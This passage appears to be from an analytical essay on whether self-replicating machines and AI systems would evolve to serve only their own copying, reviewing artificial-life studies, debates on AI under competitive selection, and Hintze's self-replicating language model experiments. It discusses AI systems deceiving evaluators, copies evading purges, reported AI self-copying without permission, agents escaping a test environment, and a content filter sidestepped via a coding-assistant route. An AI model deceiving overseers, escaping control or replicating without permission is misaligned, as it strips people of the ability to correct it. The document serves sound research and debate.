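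About one random string in 29 million can copy itself, so the ability takes up only about 25 of a program's 512 bits (2²⁵ is about 34 million). The figure is similar, about 24 bits, for the random 15-instruction replicators of LaBar and colleagues. Programs can be this simple because the computer provides a processor, memory and a ready-made copying command. A lunar factory would need a far longer blueprint because the Moon provides little besides rock and sunlight.

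Once a program can copy itself, selection favours further complexity only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and most artificial worlds soon run out of ways for complexity to be beneficial. Avida rewarded nine operations, and a program that performed all nine could gain no further rewards. In Polyworld, most populations settled on the first survival strategy that worked. The evoloops shrank until only 15 varieties could copy themselves. Tierra produced parasites and hyper-parasites, but *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* mentions a later finding that its ecological organisation tended to disappear as the programs became better at copying themselves.

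These worlds contain little for a blueprint to store information about. In nature, each species is part of other species' environment, so any new adaptation can create problems and opportunities for them, as the parasites did for Zaman's hosts. Yaeger and colleagues expect that more interactions and more ways to live would produce more complex brains, but had not tested this. Another possible gap is the exchange of instructions between lines of descent, which Knierim and colleagues believe is important in biology. They do not think the interactions in BFF model it effectively, and they call finding a good model an open problem.

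A machine on the Moon would have much richer surroundings than any of these programs, with varied ores, temperatures and terrain, and other machines. Software that stops producing novelty is therefore only weak evidence that such machines would stop too. But software goes through generations much faster. The 16,000 generations in Lenski and colleagues' experiments would take 16,000 years in factories that each needed a year to build a successor.

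### When the changes are designed

All of these experiments rely on random mutation. If people revise a machine's blueprint, or the machine redesigns its own successors, many parts can change together and still fit. A wider pipe might need ten matching changes, which an engineer can make in one revision. With one random error per billion bits, the chance that a copy contains all ten is one in 10⁹⁰.

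EQU allows a rough comparison between design and selection. The researchers wrote a 19-instruction program that performed it. Fewer than half of the evolving populations succeeded, and those took between 51 and 721 steps. The handwritten program could not copy itself, so a designer would still have had to insert it into a replicator.

Design also lets a complex feature spread faster. Suppose a feature has ten parts, each of which raises fitness by 3 percent, and each part can appear only after the previous one has taken over. In a population of 100,000, each takeover lasts 768 generations, so all ten last 7,680, not counting the wait for each mutation. If a designer introduces all ten parts together, they raise fitness by about 34 percent and take over in fewer than 80 generations. If the owners install the new design in every machine, it does not need to spread by reproduction.

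In that case, however, most of the complexity comes from the designer. Choosing one design out of eight takes three bits of information, because 2³ is 8. Over 100 such rounds, selection would contribute 300 bits. If each winning design contained a million bits of new and useful detail, the designers would contribute 100 million. In the line that Lenski and colleagues traced, 27 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed arose by random mutation, and selection kept the combinations that worked.

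Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptations therefore do not limit how complex designed machines can become. Designers could give a population of ten machines a complex feature in a single generation. The conditions still limit what selection can add to the design, because a thorough redesign can discard earlier improvements. Designers can avoid losing those improvements by keeping the parts that already work.

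A replicator's design can also prevent it from improving through random mutation. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a language model wrote a self-copying program in which every observed mutation was fatal. To improve further, a machine like that would need someone or something to redesign it.

If the machines redesigned themselves, selection could act on their ability to design. Suppose two lines of machines redesign themselves once per generation, one improving its copying speed by 1 percent each time and the other by 2 percent. After 100 generations, the second line copies itself about 2.7 times as fast as the first. If successors inherited the better design method, selection would spread it, even though selection had not produced the individual improvements. In the model of AI systems that Harris describes, people allocate the computing power, so selection would spread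 the method whose results people chose to support.

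## Whether evolved machines would serve only their own copying

The sixth premise is that evolved adaptations serve only copying, not any purpose of the people who built the first machines. It applies to features that arise through selection, since designers can build their own purposes into any features they add.

The case for the premise follows from the Price equation, which has no term for a trait's usefulness to people. Suppose a mutation makes a mining machine deliver purer ore to its owners. If purity has no effect on copying, the mutation's frequency drifts at random (a later section describes measurements of such drift in self-copying language models). If purifying the ore slows copying, selection removes the mutation, as it did the unused crane.

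Over many generations, the machines accumulate parts that raise their fitness, and they keep doing a task their designers wanted only as long as it leads to more copies. After ten thousand generations, an engineer who didn't know their history might explain every elaborate part by how it contributes to copying, as biologists explain eyes and wings. Only by luck might some of those parts, such as a better ore detector, still be useful to people.

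### Blueprints and the bodies that carry them

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave this way of thinking its best-known form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). As Freitas and Merkle report, he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a blueprint that other equipment copies. He called organisms vehicles, which carry the genes and die while copies of the genes continue. In a machine of von Neumann's type, the blueprint would be the replicator in Dawkins's sense and the body would be the vehicle.

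Dawkins also distinguished active replicators, which affect their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which don't. A section of blueprint that describes a drill is active, while a comment for engineers is passive.

On this view, selection preserves a body only if its survival leads to more copies of the blueprint. Suppose a machine builds two offspring and then stands idle until it rusts. A mutation makes it take itself apart instead, which yields enough metal for half of another offspring. Its fitness rises from 2 to 2.5, so the mutation spreads even though it destroys every machine that has it.

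The distinction is less clear for machines that inspect their own bodies and build copies of whatever they find, like those Laing proposed. The philosopher Robert Brandon, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, allows that an organism could itself count as a replicator if the copying were direct and accurate enough.

### Why a feature spread and what a machine pursues

Saying that a feature is "for copying" explains why it became common, but doesn't describe anything the machine wants. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The moth doesn't know what the pattern does, and its genes have no intentions. They have "interests" only in the sense that their future numbers depend on whether the pattern works.

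The same applies to a machine with a more active controller. Suppose selection favours mining machines that move towards shiny objects, because most shiny objects are metal. This behaviour spread because it led to more copies, but each machine pursues shininess rather than copies. If someone scattered mirrors across the site, the machines would waste time on them.

Animals pursue food, safety or company, and most have no concept of reproduction. *Instrumental succession* calls such aims intermediate goals, which natural selection has shaped to serve reproduction. People can pursue them at the expense of reproduction. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that birth rates have fallen in many countries, even though far fewer children now die. Evolved machines might also pursue ends that have little to do with copying, including some that their owners would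 welcome.

Selection can eventually correct an aim that reduces copying, provided suitable mutations arise. If machines that are drawn to mirrors leave 10 percent fewer offspring than machines that ignore them, a variant that ignores mirrors could grow from one in a million to half the population in about 130 generations. But selection would not correct an aim that does not reduce copying. Although the premise is mostly right about why complex adaptations spread, it is therefore often wrong about what the machines pursue.

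This distinction doesn't make the machines safe. Machines that pursue only refined metal might dismantle a railway, even if nothing in their controllers represents copying. A machine can also have dangerous aims without having evolved. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes an argument, called instrumental convergence, that a sufficiently intelligent system would protect itself because it can achieve almost no goal if someone destroys it. That argument could be right even if no machine ever copied itself.

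### Breeding machines for service

Wheat and dogs have multiplied because people find them useful, so their adaptations serve people as well as their own copying. Machines that people copy for their usefulness could evolve in the same way. Boudry and Friederich use the biological test for domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or prevent those dogs from breeding, so meekness raises a dog's fitness. By the same test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

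Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders' preferences already explain a spaniel's floppy ears. They accept that it is technically correct to describe the spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders with those ears, but say this adds nothing. Domestication is therefore a clear exception to the claim that adaptations serve only copying. It does not guarantee safety, however, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed machines to kill.

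But owners who select for usefulness may get machines that only seem useful. Suppose the owners copy each machine in proportion to the delivery shown on its gauge. This reading is the true delivery plus the gauge's error, and offspring inherit both. If true deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms and gauge errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, the variances are 100 and 400, so four fifths of the rise in gauge readings will come from gauges that read too high.

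Boudry and Friederich consider a more elaborate form of this objection, in which an intelligent machine understands the test and hides its selfish aims. They reply that a machine must already be selfish to do this, so the argument risks assuming what it is meant to prove. They add that in an evolutionary version, the deception would have to grow over many generations without the designers responding.

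The first reply doesn't apply to the faulty gauges, because selection can favour a high reading in a machine that has no aims. The second is more convincing, because owners who weigh the ore would notice the discrepancy and could stop copying those machines. Breeding for service therefore works to the extent that the owners can measure the service itself.

### Cooperation and policing

Selection can sometimes favour machines that help others instead of taking whatever they can. If a machine gives up one offspring so that another with the same blueprint can build two more, the number of copies of that blueprint rises. Biologists use this reasoning to explain why animals help their relatives. Machines with identical blueprints would be as closely related as identical twins, so such help might evolve easily among them, but it would not extend to their owners.

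Cooperating replicators can also become parts of a larger one. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes evolutionary changes that alter the units of evolution. An animal's body, for instance, consists of cells whose ancestors lived separately. Cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, and bodies that suppress them leave more offspring, so defences against cancer have evolved.

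Self-copying machines might evolve similar defences. Suppose each colony of mining machines shares a furnace, and some mutants use the furnace without helping to maintain it. The mutants copy themselves faster than their neighbours. But if every new colony starts from a single machine, any colony a mutant starts will consist entirely of mutants, and its furnace will soon fail.

If a sound colony founds two others before it wears out, a mutant colony founds only one, and 6 percent of the founders from sound colonies are mutants, then sound colonies settle at 88 percent of the total. If sound colonies inspected their members and reduced the 6 percent to 1 percent, their share would rise to 98 percent, ignoring the output that inspection uses. A colony could use up to 5 percent of its output on inspection and still found more sound colonies than it would without inspection.

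This kind of policing suppresses selfish machines, but it spreads because it helps the colony copy itself. The sixth premise therefore still holds, with the colony as the replicator. Policing could even work against the owners, because an inspection that removed machines for neglecting the furnace would also remove any that spent their time delivering ore.

People might be safer if they and the machines were parts of the same larger unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". They compare this with the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. One of the microbes became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it. Machines that could multiply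 without people would not depend on them in this way. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares the idea with people's relationship to their smartphones, and cautions that present trends in AI are not yet evidence of a change on that scale.

### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the evolutionary argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Boudry and Friederich present his argument as follows.

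1. There are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. This is enough for natural selection.
2. Companies and governments compete, so they adopt the most effective systems and let them make more and more decisions.
3. The systems that succeed "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".
4. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or when others return favours. Those circumstances are unlikely to exist between people and much more capable AI systems.

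*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI system acts selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control over them. Hendrycks therefore does not need to assume that these systems have selfish desires.

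The third step is the most doubtful. Competition favours whatever traits get a system copied, and those traits may or may not reduce human control. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then predicts that machines will have the traits of creatures that evolved in the wild. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that whether the result is selfish depends on that difference.

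They compare AI development with breeding, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. AI development is less Darwinian than evolution in the wild because engineers can make large changes with some idea of their effects, and they borrow improvements from competing systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep.

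Market competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and regulators punish dangerous ones. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and its workings are obscure. Airline passengers also have a strong reason to avoid an unsafe airline, because they would be on the plane if it crashed. If an AI system's failures mainly hurt other people, or appear only years later, its customers have less reason to choose a safer one.

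### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. They write that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites, which used their neighbours' copying routines, are an example.

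*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, casts doubt on the idea that breeding would keep AI under control. It explains that breeders have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control. A cow's milk yield would be an example. AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping them.

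Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill and a desire to escape are separate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write programs and use other computers.

A second dispute is about the number of breeders. Anyone can copy and alter an AI model whose developers have released its internal numerical values, and Müller and colleagues think that so many users with different aims would resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without central control, and that varied preferences make the systems less likely to all evolve in the same direction. He adds that if some users select AI systems for being addictive, the systems still serve a human purpose, as cigarettes do.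 That is a good objection to the sixth premise, but such systems would still harm the people who become addicted.

Testing is a problem even with a single careful breeder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 trials, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Boudry points out that breeders have always worked this way, without understanding genes. But breeders have had failures too, and he and Friederich mention one such failure, in which potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

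Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and that attempts to remove them would select for those hardest to remove. Suppose a million copies are loose and a thousand of them can evade detection. A purge that destroys 99 percent of the detectable copies leaves about 10,000 of them, so the evasive copies go from 0.1 percent of the population to 9 percent. If the survivors then multiply at equal rates, a second purge raises the evasive share to 91 percent.

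Boudry expects a long contest between such systems and their pursuers, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, whereas the predators in the *Lotka-Volterra* model of space probes could also live on raw material, and they drove their prey to extinction. An AI system that needed only computers and electricity would lose nothing directly if people disappeared, unless it depended on them to run the power stations.

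The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to this stage. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. Boudry replies that people have controlled the reproduction of AI throughout its history. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which programs rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

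In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that existing AI systems have only narrow, programmed goals, unlike the persistent drives of evolved creatures. A reader commenting on the essay objects that a system needs only competence, not malice, to act against people, and cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that AI systems can do harm without drives inherited through generations of selection in the wild. Because the agents did not evolve that way, the incident provides little evidence about whether such selection would favour copying alone.

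### Losing what people value without a malfunction

AI systems that escaped human control might still not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems could plan their own evolution, and they expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases.

That would protect what people value only if the systems could control the competition among themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. This can happen even if every individual works exactly as its designers intended.

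Suppose a population includes two kinds of machine with minds like ours. One kind works all the time and copies itself every 10 days. The other spends a tenth of its time on music and friendship, so it takes about 11 days to copy itself. As with the craneless mining machines, the faster kind takes over. The ratio of faster to slower machines doubles about every 100 days, so it rises about a thousandfold in 1,000 days. A machine that enjoys music can foresee this but cannot prevent it by planning only its own future, because giving up music to keep pace would also make the music disappear.

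Music or friendship could persist among the machines if it helped them copy themselves. Friendship might help if friends shared tools. Human pleasures and attachments evolved, after all. But people also value things that may never help a machine copy itself, and competition could eliminate those.

Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what counts as fitness. In the example, a rule might limit both kinds of machine to one copy every 11 days, so that giving up music brought no advantage. The policy must be global because any group that ignored it could grow. If a thousandth of the population ignored the rule, worked all the time and competed with the others for the same material, it would equal the rest in number after about 1,000 days.

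### Who controls the copying

Whether adaptations serve copying alone depends on who or what determines which machines get copied. If the only limits are metal and power, selection favours the machines that are best at obtaining them. If people decide, and can measure the service they want, selection favours machines that provide that service. If the decision depends on a faulty gauge, selection favours machines that produce high readings, even if they don't provide the service well.

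People could make nearly all the copies at first and still lose control. Suppose they build a million machines in every generation, and one machine escapes and starts a line that copies itself without their permission, averaging 1.1 working offspring per machine. At first, people control 99.9999 percent of the copying. But if the escaped line survives its first few generations, it reaches a million machines after about 145 generations. Its adaptations serve only its own copying from the beginning.

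Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A natural candidate is the average number of unsupervised offspring per escaped machine. If it is above 1, the line can keep growing until it runs short of resources. If it is 0.9, each escape leads to about ten machines in total, on average, before the line dies out. Even then, each of those machines is another chance for a mutation to raise the average above 1.

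## Experiments with language models that copy themselves

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In a November 2026 preprint, Hintze turned such models into replicators and measured their copying errors, inheritance, fitness and drift. This tests several of the argument's premises in one system. The preprint has a single author and has not yet passed peer review.

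### Copying the file or training a successor

A computer can copy a language model like any other file. The copy has the same weights as the original, so selection has no differences to act on. Hintze therefore holds that a model that copies its own file can replicate but cannot evolve. This slightly idealises copying, which can introduce errors. A model with 0.6 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 10 billion bits, so at one error per billion bits, a copy would contain about ten errors. A checksum would catch nearly all such faulty copies.

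A language model can also copy itself by writing out a text from which a new model learns. This copying is inexact because the model gives every possible next character a probability, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even if the right character has a probability of 99.98 percent, a wrong one appears about once in 5,000 characters.

Hintze compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce:

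| What the successor inherits | Source of changes | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| A text that trains it | Random choices in writing the text | Training a small model | Evolves |
| The weights, with random changes | The changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
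| A text, and part of its parent's knowledge | Random choices in writing the text | Days of training | Copies the text well but the knowledge poorly |
| The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | A short round of extra training | Not tested |

For most of the experiments he used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so that it was practical to train every generation from scratch. Each model's blueprint, which he calls its genome, is a program a few thousand characters long. One generation goes as follows.

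1. A sandbox, which is an isolated area of a computer, gives the parent the opening phrase "Let there be life!", and the parent writes out a blueprint one character at a time.
2. The sandbox runs the blueprint as a program, which sets up a new network with random weights.
3. The program trains the new network to respond to the opening phrase with that same blueprint.
4. The sandbox gives the new network the opening phrase, and the cycle repeats.

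As in von Neumann's design, the blueprint serves both as instructions and as something to copy. The sandbox fixes how randomly a replicator picks characters, so a replicator can make fewer errors only by learning its blueprint more thoroughly. The sandbox also prevents replicators from reading one another's folders, so an offspring cannot copy its parent's weights and must inherit everything through the blueprint.

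The sandbox supplies a lot, including the computing power and the software that runs each program. Hintze has a good answer to the objection that his models are therefore not really replicators: every organism relies on its surroundings, and viruses evolve even though they use their hosts' copying machinery. But the experiments cannot show whether such replicators could obtain computing power for themselves.

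The self-copying programs that Schmidgall described varied only through deliberate random changes to a few settings. Here the copying process itself introduces errors, and they can occur anywhere in the blueprint.

### Fatal errors and harmless ones

Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, wrote the first blueprint, which has 1,791 characters. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and examined 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, a fidelity of about 72 percent. For a text of this length, that means about one wrong character in 5,400, nearly 200 times the error rate that Ellery and Eiben give for spacecraft communications.

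The other 17 offspring all contained errors, and every error was fatal. In one, the program saved its trained network under a misspelt name, so the sandbox could not find it. Drexler's argument about brittle designs fits this replicator well, because its blueprint is almost all code, and nearly any wrong character stops the code from working.

No altered copy of the first blueprint could reproduce, so it could not be used to test whether errors are inherited. Hintze therefore added 1,027 characters of comments, which each generation copies but the computer never runs. About 36 percent of randomly placed errors would fall in these comments. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs.", and the replicator still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The second premise therefore holds for these replicators, although the misspelling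 had no effect on fitness.

Some other language models could also write a working blueprint. Hintze gave a description of the sandbox to nine leading models, and five of them wrote blueprints whose offspring could reproduce. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 models that he ran on local computers did. A content filter blocked the direct request to Opus 5.5, although the same model, working as a coding assistant, had written all the study's blueprints. The model also ran the experiments and helped to analyse the data, under Hintze's review.

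### Better copying on a fixed budget

To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze deliberately made a poor copier. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Its blueprint includes 48 short lines that add to or subtract from settings such as the size of the network and how fast it learns. Each setting depends on several lines, so a mutation that destroys one line shifts the setting a little and leaves the program working, like the mutation that made a machine's arm a millimetre longer.

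The population had 100 places, and each replicator had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some of these to train its own network and one trillion for each offspring:

offspring = (budget − cost of own training) / cost per offspring

The founder used 15.6 trillion operations on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The sandbox then pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 replicators from them at random, including some that would not work.

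In 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 percent to 92 percent. The population came close to failing first, with only 7 to 12 working replicators in each of generations 1 to 3. By the end there were 88, all with the same two mutations:

| Replicator | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
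| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly larger. Training therefore took more computation, so a network with the mutation had three fewer offspring than the founder but six times as many exact copies. The mutation spread because only offspring that can reproduce contribute to fitness. The second mutation made the network learn faster.

Each mutation deleted the break between two lines, joining them into one line that the program could not read and so skipped. Both mutations improved the network by removing instructions that had hindered it. This supports the third premise, that some altered copies leave more descendants, but it is little evidence that selection will build new features. The result also comes from one population, whose founder was designed to be easy to improve.

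In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little computing their training used, without counting their working offspring. One mutant had lost the lines that controlled its settings, so it barely trained its network and filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Within the fixed budget, that mutant could have had up to 40 offspring, but its fitness would have been zero. Owners of self-copying machines would run the same risk if they chose the fastest builders without testing what those machines built.

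### Three long lineages

Following a population for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation, so Hintze followed single lineages. At each step, he compared some of the current replicator's offspring and continued with the best, even if it was worse than its parent. This is closer to selective breeding than to competition within a population.

In the first two lineages, selection favoured accurate and cheap copying:

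fitness = (share of offspring that work)² / computing used per copy

Squaring the share makes the result proportional to the number of working grandchildren for a given amount of computing.

The first lineage carried a shortened version of Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, a story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. The story was in the comments, so each generation copied it but it had no effect. Over the lineage, the computing needed to make each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion.

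Along the way, selection removed the network's attention layer, the part that lets a language model use earlier text to predict what comes next. Most language models need attention because they deal with many different texts, and nearly all of their usefulness depends on it. In the sandbox, this one only had to produce its own blueprint, so a table of which character belongs in which position was enough.

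The story also changed, losing its title and some of its words, and "answer" became "answe". By step 300, it scored 0.25 on an automatic measure of how far its meaning had moved from the original, where identical texts score 0. Two deletions shortened it from 2,141 characters to 1,282. A shorter blueprint takes less work to copy, so selection would have favoured these deletions, while the spelling changes were drift.

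The second lineage carried 100 facts, each written as a question and an answer. A network trained only to recite its blueprint could reproduce all 100 lines but could not answer any of the questions. Hintze therefore used a blueprint that also trained the network on each question separately. The founder answered all of them, but selection did not depend on the answers.

After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 facts had mutated, mostly in the question, and the network answered 84 questions correctly. At that rate, half the facts would have mutated after about 700 steps. No helpful mutations appeared in the lineage, and only one of the 601 offspring tested developed a network that differed from its parent's. Such replicators could gradually lose the knowledge people use them for while still copying themselves as well as before.

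### Learning to catch blocks

The third lineage had to evolve an ability that its founder lacked. The task was a simple computer game in which an agent moves left or right beneath a falling block and must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent's sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so it cannot tell the two apart at a glance and has to remember what it has already seen.

A table of 64 letters in the blueprint controls the agent. Each letter determines what the agent does, and what it remembers, for one combination of sensor readings and memory. There are 12 possible letters, which allows about 10⁶⁹ tables. Fitness was the share of 80 trials that the agent handled correctly, and did not take into account the resources used in copying.

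A network that had memorised its blueprint thoroughly would seldom have varied the table. The blueprint therefore trained the network on several versions of its own text with different letters in the table, which made the network's predictions uncertain for those letters but not for the rest of the blueprint. Offspring differed from their parent in about four of the table's 64 letters, and 16 out of 20 were identical to it everywhere else.

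| Step | Share of trials handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Start | 47.5 percent |
| 8 | 80 percent |
| 41 | 90 percent |
| 72 | 96 percent |
| 107 | 100 percent |

The best possible agent without memory scores 77.5 percent, so the lineage was already using memory by step 8. When Hintze held the final agent's memory fixed, its score fell to 50 percent. Some letters evidently recorded what the agent had seen and others used that record, which makes this the closest thing to a complex adaptation in the experiments. It evolved after only about 2,100 offspring had been scored, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

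However, the experimenter had supplied much of the structure from the start, including the memory, the 64 places to fill, a mechanism that aimed mutations at them, and a score that could rise one trial at a time. The graded rewards in the Avida experiments of Lenski and colleagues played a similar part. The language model could carry and vary the table, but the same search improved about as quickly in 30 simulated lineages that had no language model, where an ordinary program made the mutations.

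Meanwhile, parts of the copying machinery decayed. At step 2, a mutation damaged the rule for ending training early. In two thirds of the replicators, training then ran to its maximum length, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy. At step 97, another mutation damaged the mechanism that varied the table, leaving it unable to write three of the 12 letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score ten steps later, but it had become less able to adapt to a different task. The lineage survived both faults because the selection procedure required only a good score and at least one working offspring.

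### When the weights are inherited

Training every successor from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried replicators that pass on their weights directly, with a few random changes. Each model writes a program that copies its weights and mutates them. The program also contains a table for the block-catching game. A mistake in writing the program affects only that replicator and how it builds its offspring, whereas a changed weight is inherited.

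He ran 100 populations of 100 replicators at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each replicator had 10,761 weights. The founders handled half of the trials correctly, and about 90 percent of the replicators worked at the start.

| Average number of changed weights per copy | Average score at the end | Highest score of any population | Replicators that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
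| 1.1 | 57 percent | 65 percent | Most populations died out |
| 0.32 | 59 percent | 73 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.11 | 60 percent | 77 percent | 61 percent |
| 0.03 | 57 percent | 68 percent | 75 percent |

Selection for the task was strong. Each extra trial a replicator handled correctly raised its fitness by 20 percent, so one that handled 48 of the 80 trials correctly was 4.3 times as fit as a founder that handled 40. Yet no population came near the perfect score that the earlier lineage had reached in 107 steps.

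The difference arose because a changed weight could alter the program code as easily as the table, and code made up about 70 percent of the text. Most mutations that changed the text therefore damaged the replicator's ability to copy itself. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out in a mutational meltdown, half of them within about 1,300 generations. At the next highest rate, 12 died out.

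Another 12 populations at the highest mutation rate stopped mutating. Nearly all their working members had begun to write two extra characters that turned the mutating instruction into a comment, which the computer ignored, so they copied their weights exactly. This change arose independently in each population.

The change spread because a replicator that makes exact copies loses no offspring to fatal mutations. If mutation kills a tenth of an ordinary replicator's offspring, a replicator that never mutates has about 11 percent more surviving offspring, enough to take over a population of 100 in about 84 generations. Its descendants cannot easily reverse the change, because they no longer mutate.

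Hintze tried to prevent this by giving zero fitness to every offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out. He concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself, since a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which no living thing can do.

If that conclusion held generally, the first premise could stop being true after evolution had begun, even without a safeguard from the designers. But the evidence is narrow, because all 12 cases arose in one design, on a task that never changed, and at a mutation rate that killed most of the other populations. In a changing environment, a population that no longer mutated could lose to one that still did, if such a rival had survived.

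### Teaching a successor

The tiny models had little to pass on except their blueprints. To test how well a more capable model could reproduce, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 600 million weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. No blueprint could hold that much text, so the successor had to learn from what its parent wrote.

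The parent produced a large amount of text without any particular prompt. A new network with random weights then learned to match the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token. The new network also occasionally practised writing out the blueprint.

To measure how much ability survived, Hintze used seven standard tests and corrected for guessing:

recovery = (successor's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

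For instance, on a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25 percent. If the parent scored 65 percent and the successor 39.4 percent, recovery would be 0.36. That was the actual average across the seven tests after the successor had learned from 2 billion tokens, so it had gained only about a third of its parent's ability. Other tests showed similar losses:

| Test | Parent | Successor |
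|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that succeeded | 81 percent | 39 percent |
| Attempts at medium tasks that succeeded | 64 percent | 14 percent |
| Attempts at hard tasks that succeeded | 34 percent | 0 percent |

The successor kept half of the facts its parent was surest of and a quarter of the rest. It copied the blueprint much better than the facts. Of 16 further blueprints it wrote, 11 were exact and two others also worked.

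Zhang and colleagues discuss a related problem called model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models produce less varied text with each generation. They argue that this would affect even a system with a perfect description of itself. If every successor recovered 36 percent of its parent's ability, the second generation of successors would have 13 percent of the original's ability and the third less than 5 percent.

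Hintze trained one grandchild, using a blueprint from a less thoroughly trained successor. The grandchild learned from only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring, so repeated reproduction by a model of this size has not been demonstrated.

More training would probably improve the successor, but the measurements do not show by how much. The curve that fits them best levels off at a recovery of 0.41, though a straight line that keeps rising fits about as well. Training the successor on 2 billion tokens took two days on a rented professional processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Training a population of 100 on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one of those graphics cards. Better hardware and training methods could shorten that considerably.

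Models that can write a blueprint are larger than those that are practical to train. The 0.6-billion-weight model could not write a blueprint, so Hintze first had to train it to recite one. The smallest model in his tests that could write a working blueprint was 45 times larger.

### Inheriting what a model has learned

Hintze left one mode untested, which might avoid both exact copying and the losses of teaching. A model would copy its weights, then train the copy further on texts that the copy also inherits. If those texts changed from one generation to the next, the copies would differ without having to learn everything again. Hintze mentions existing systems that write their own training data, and others that combine and mutate the weights of several models, but knows of none in which the training texts are inherited, mutated and selected.

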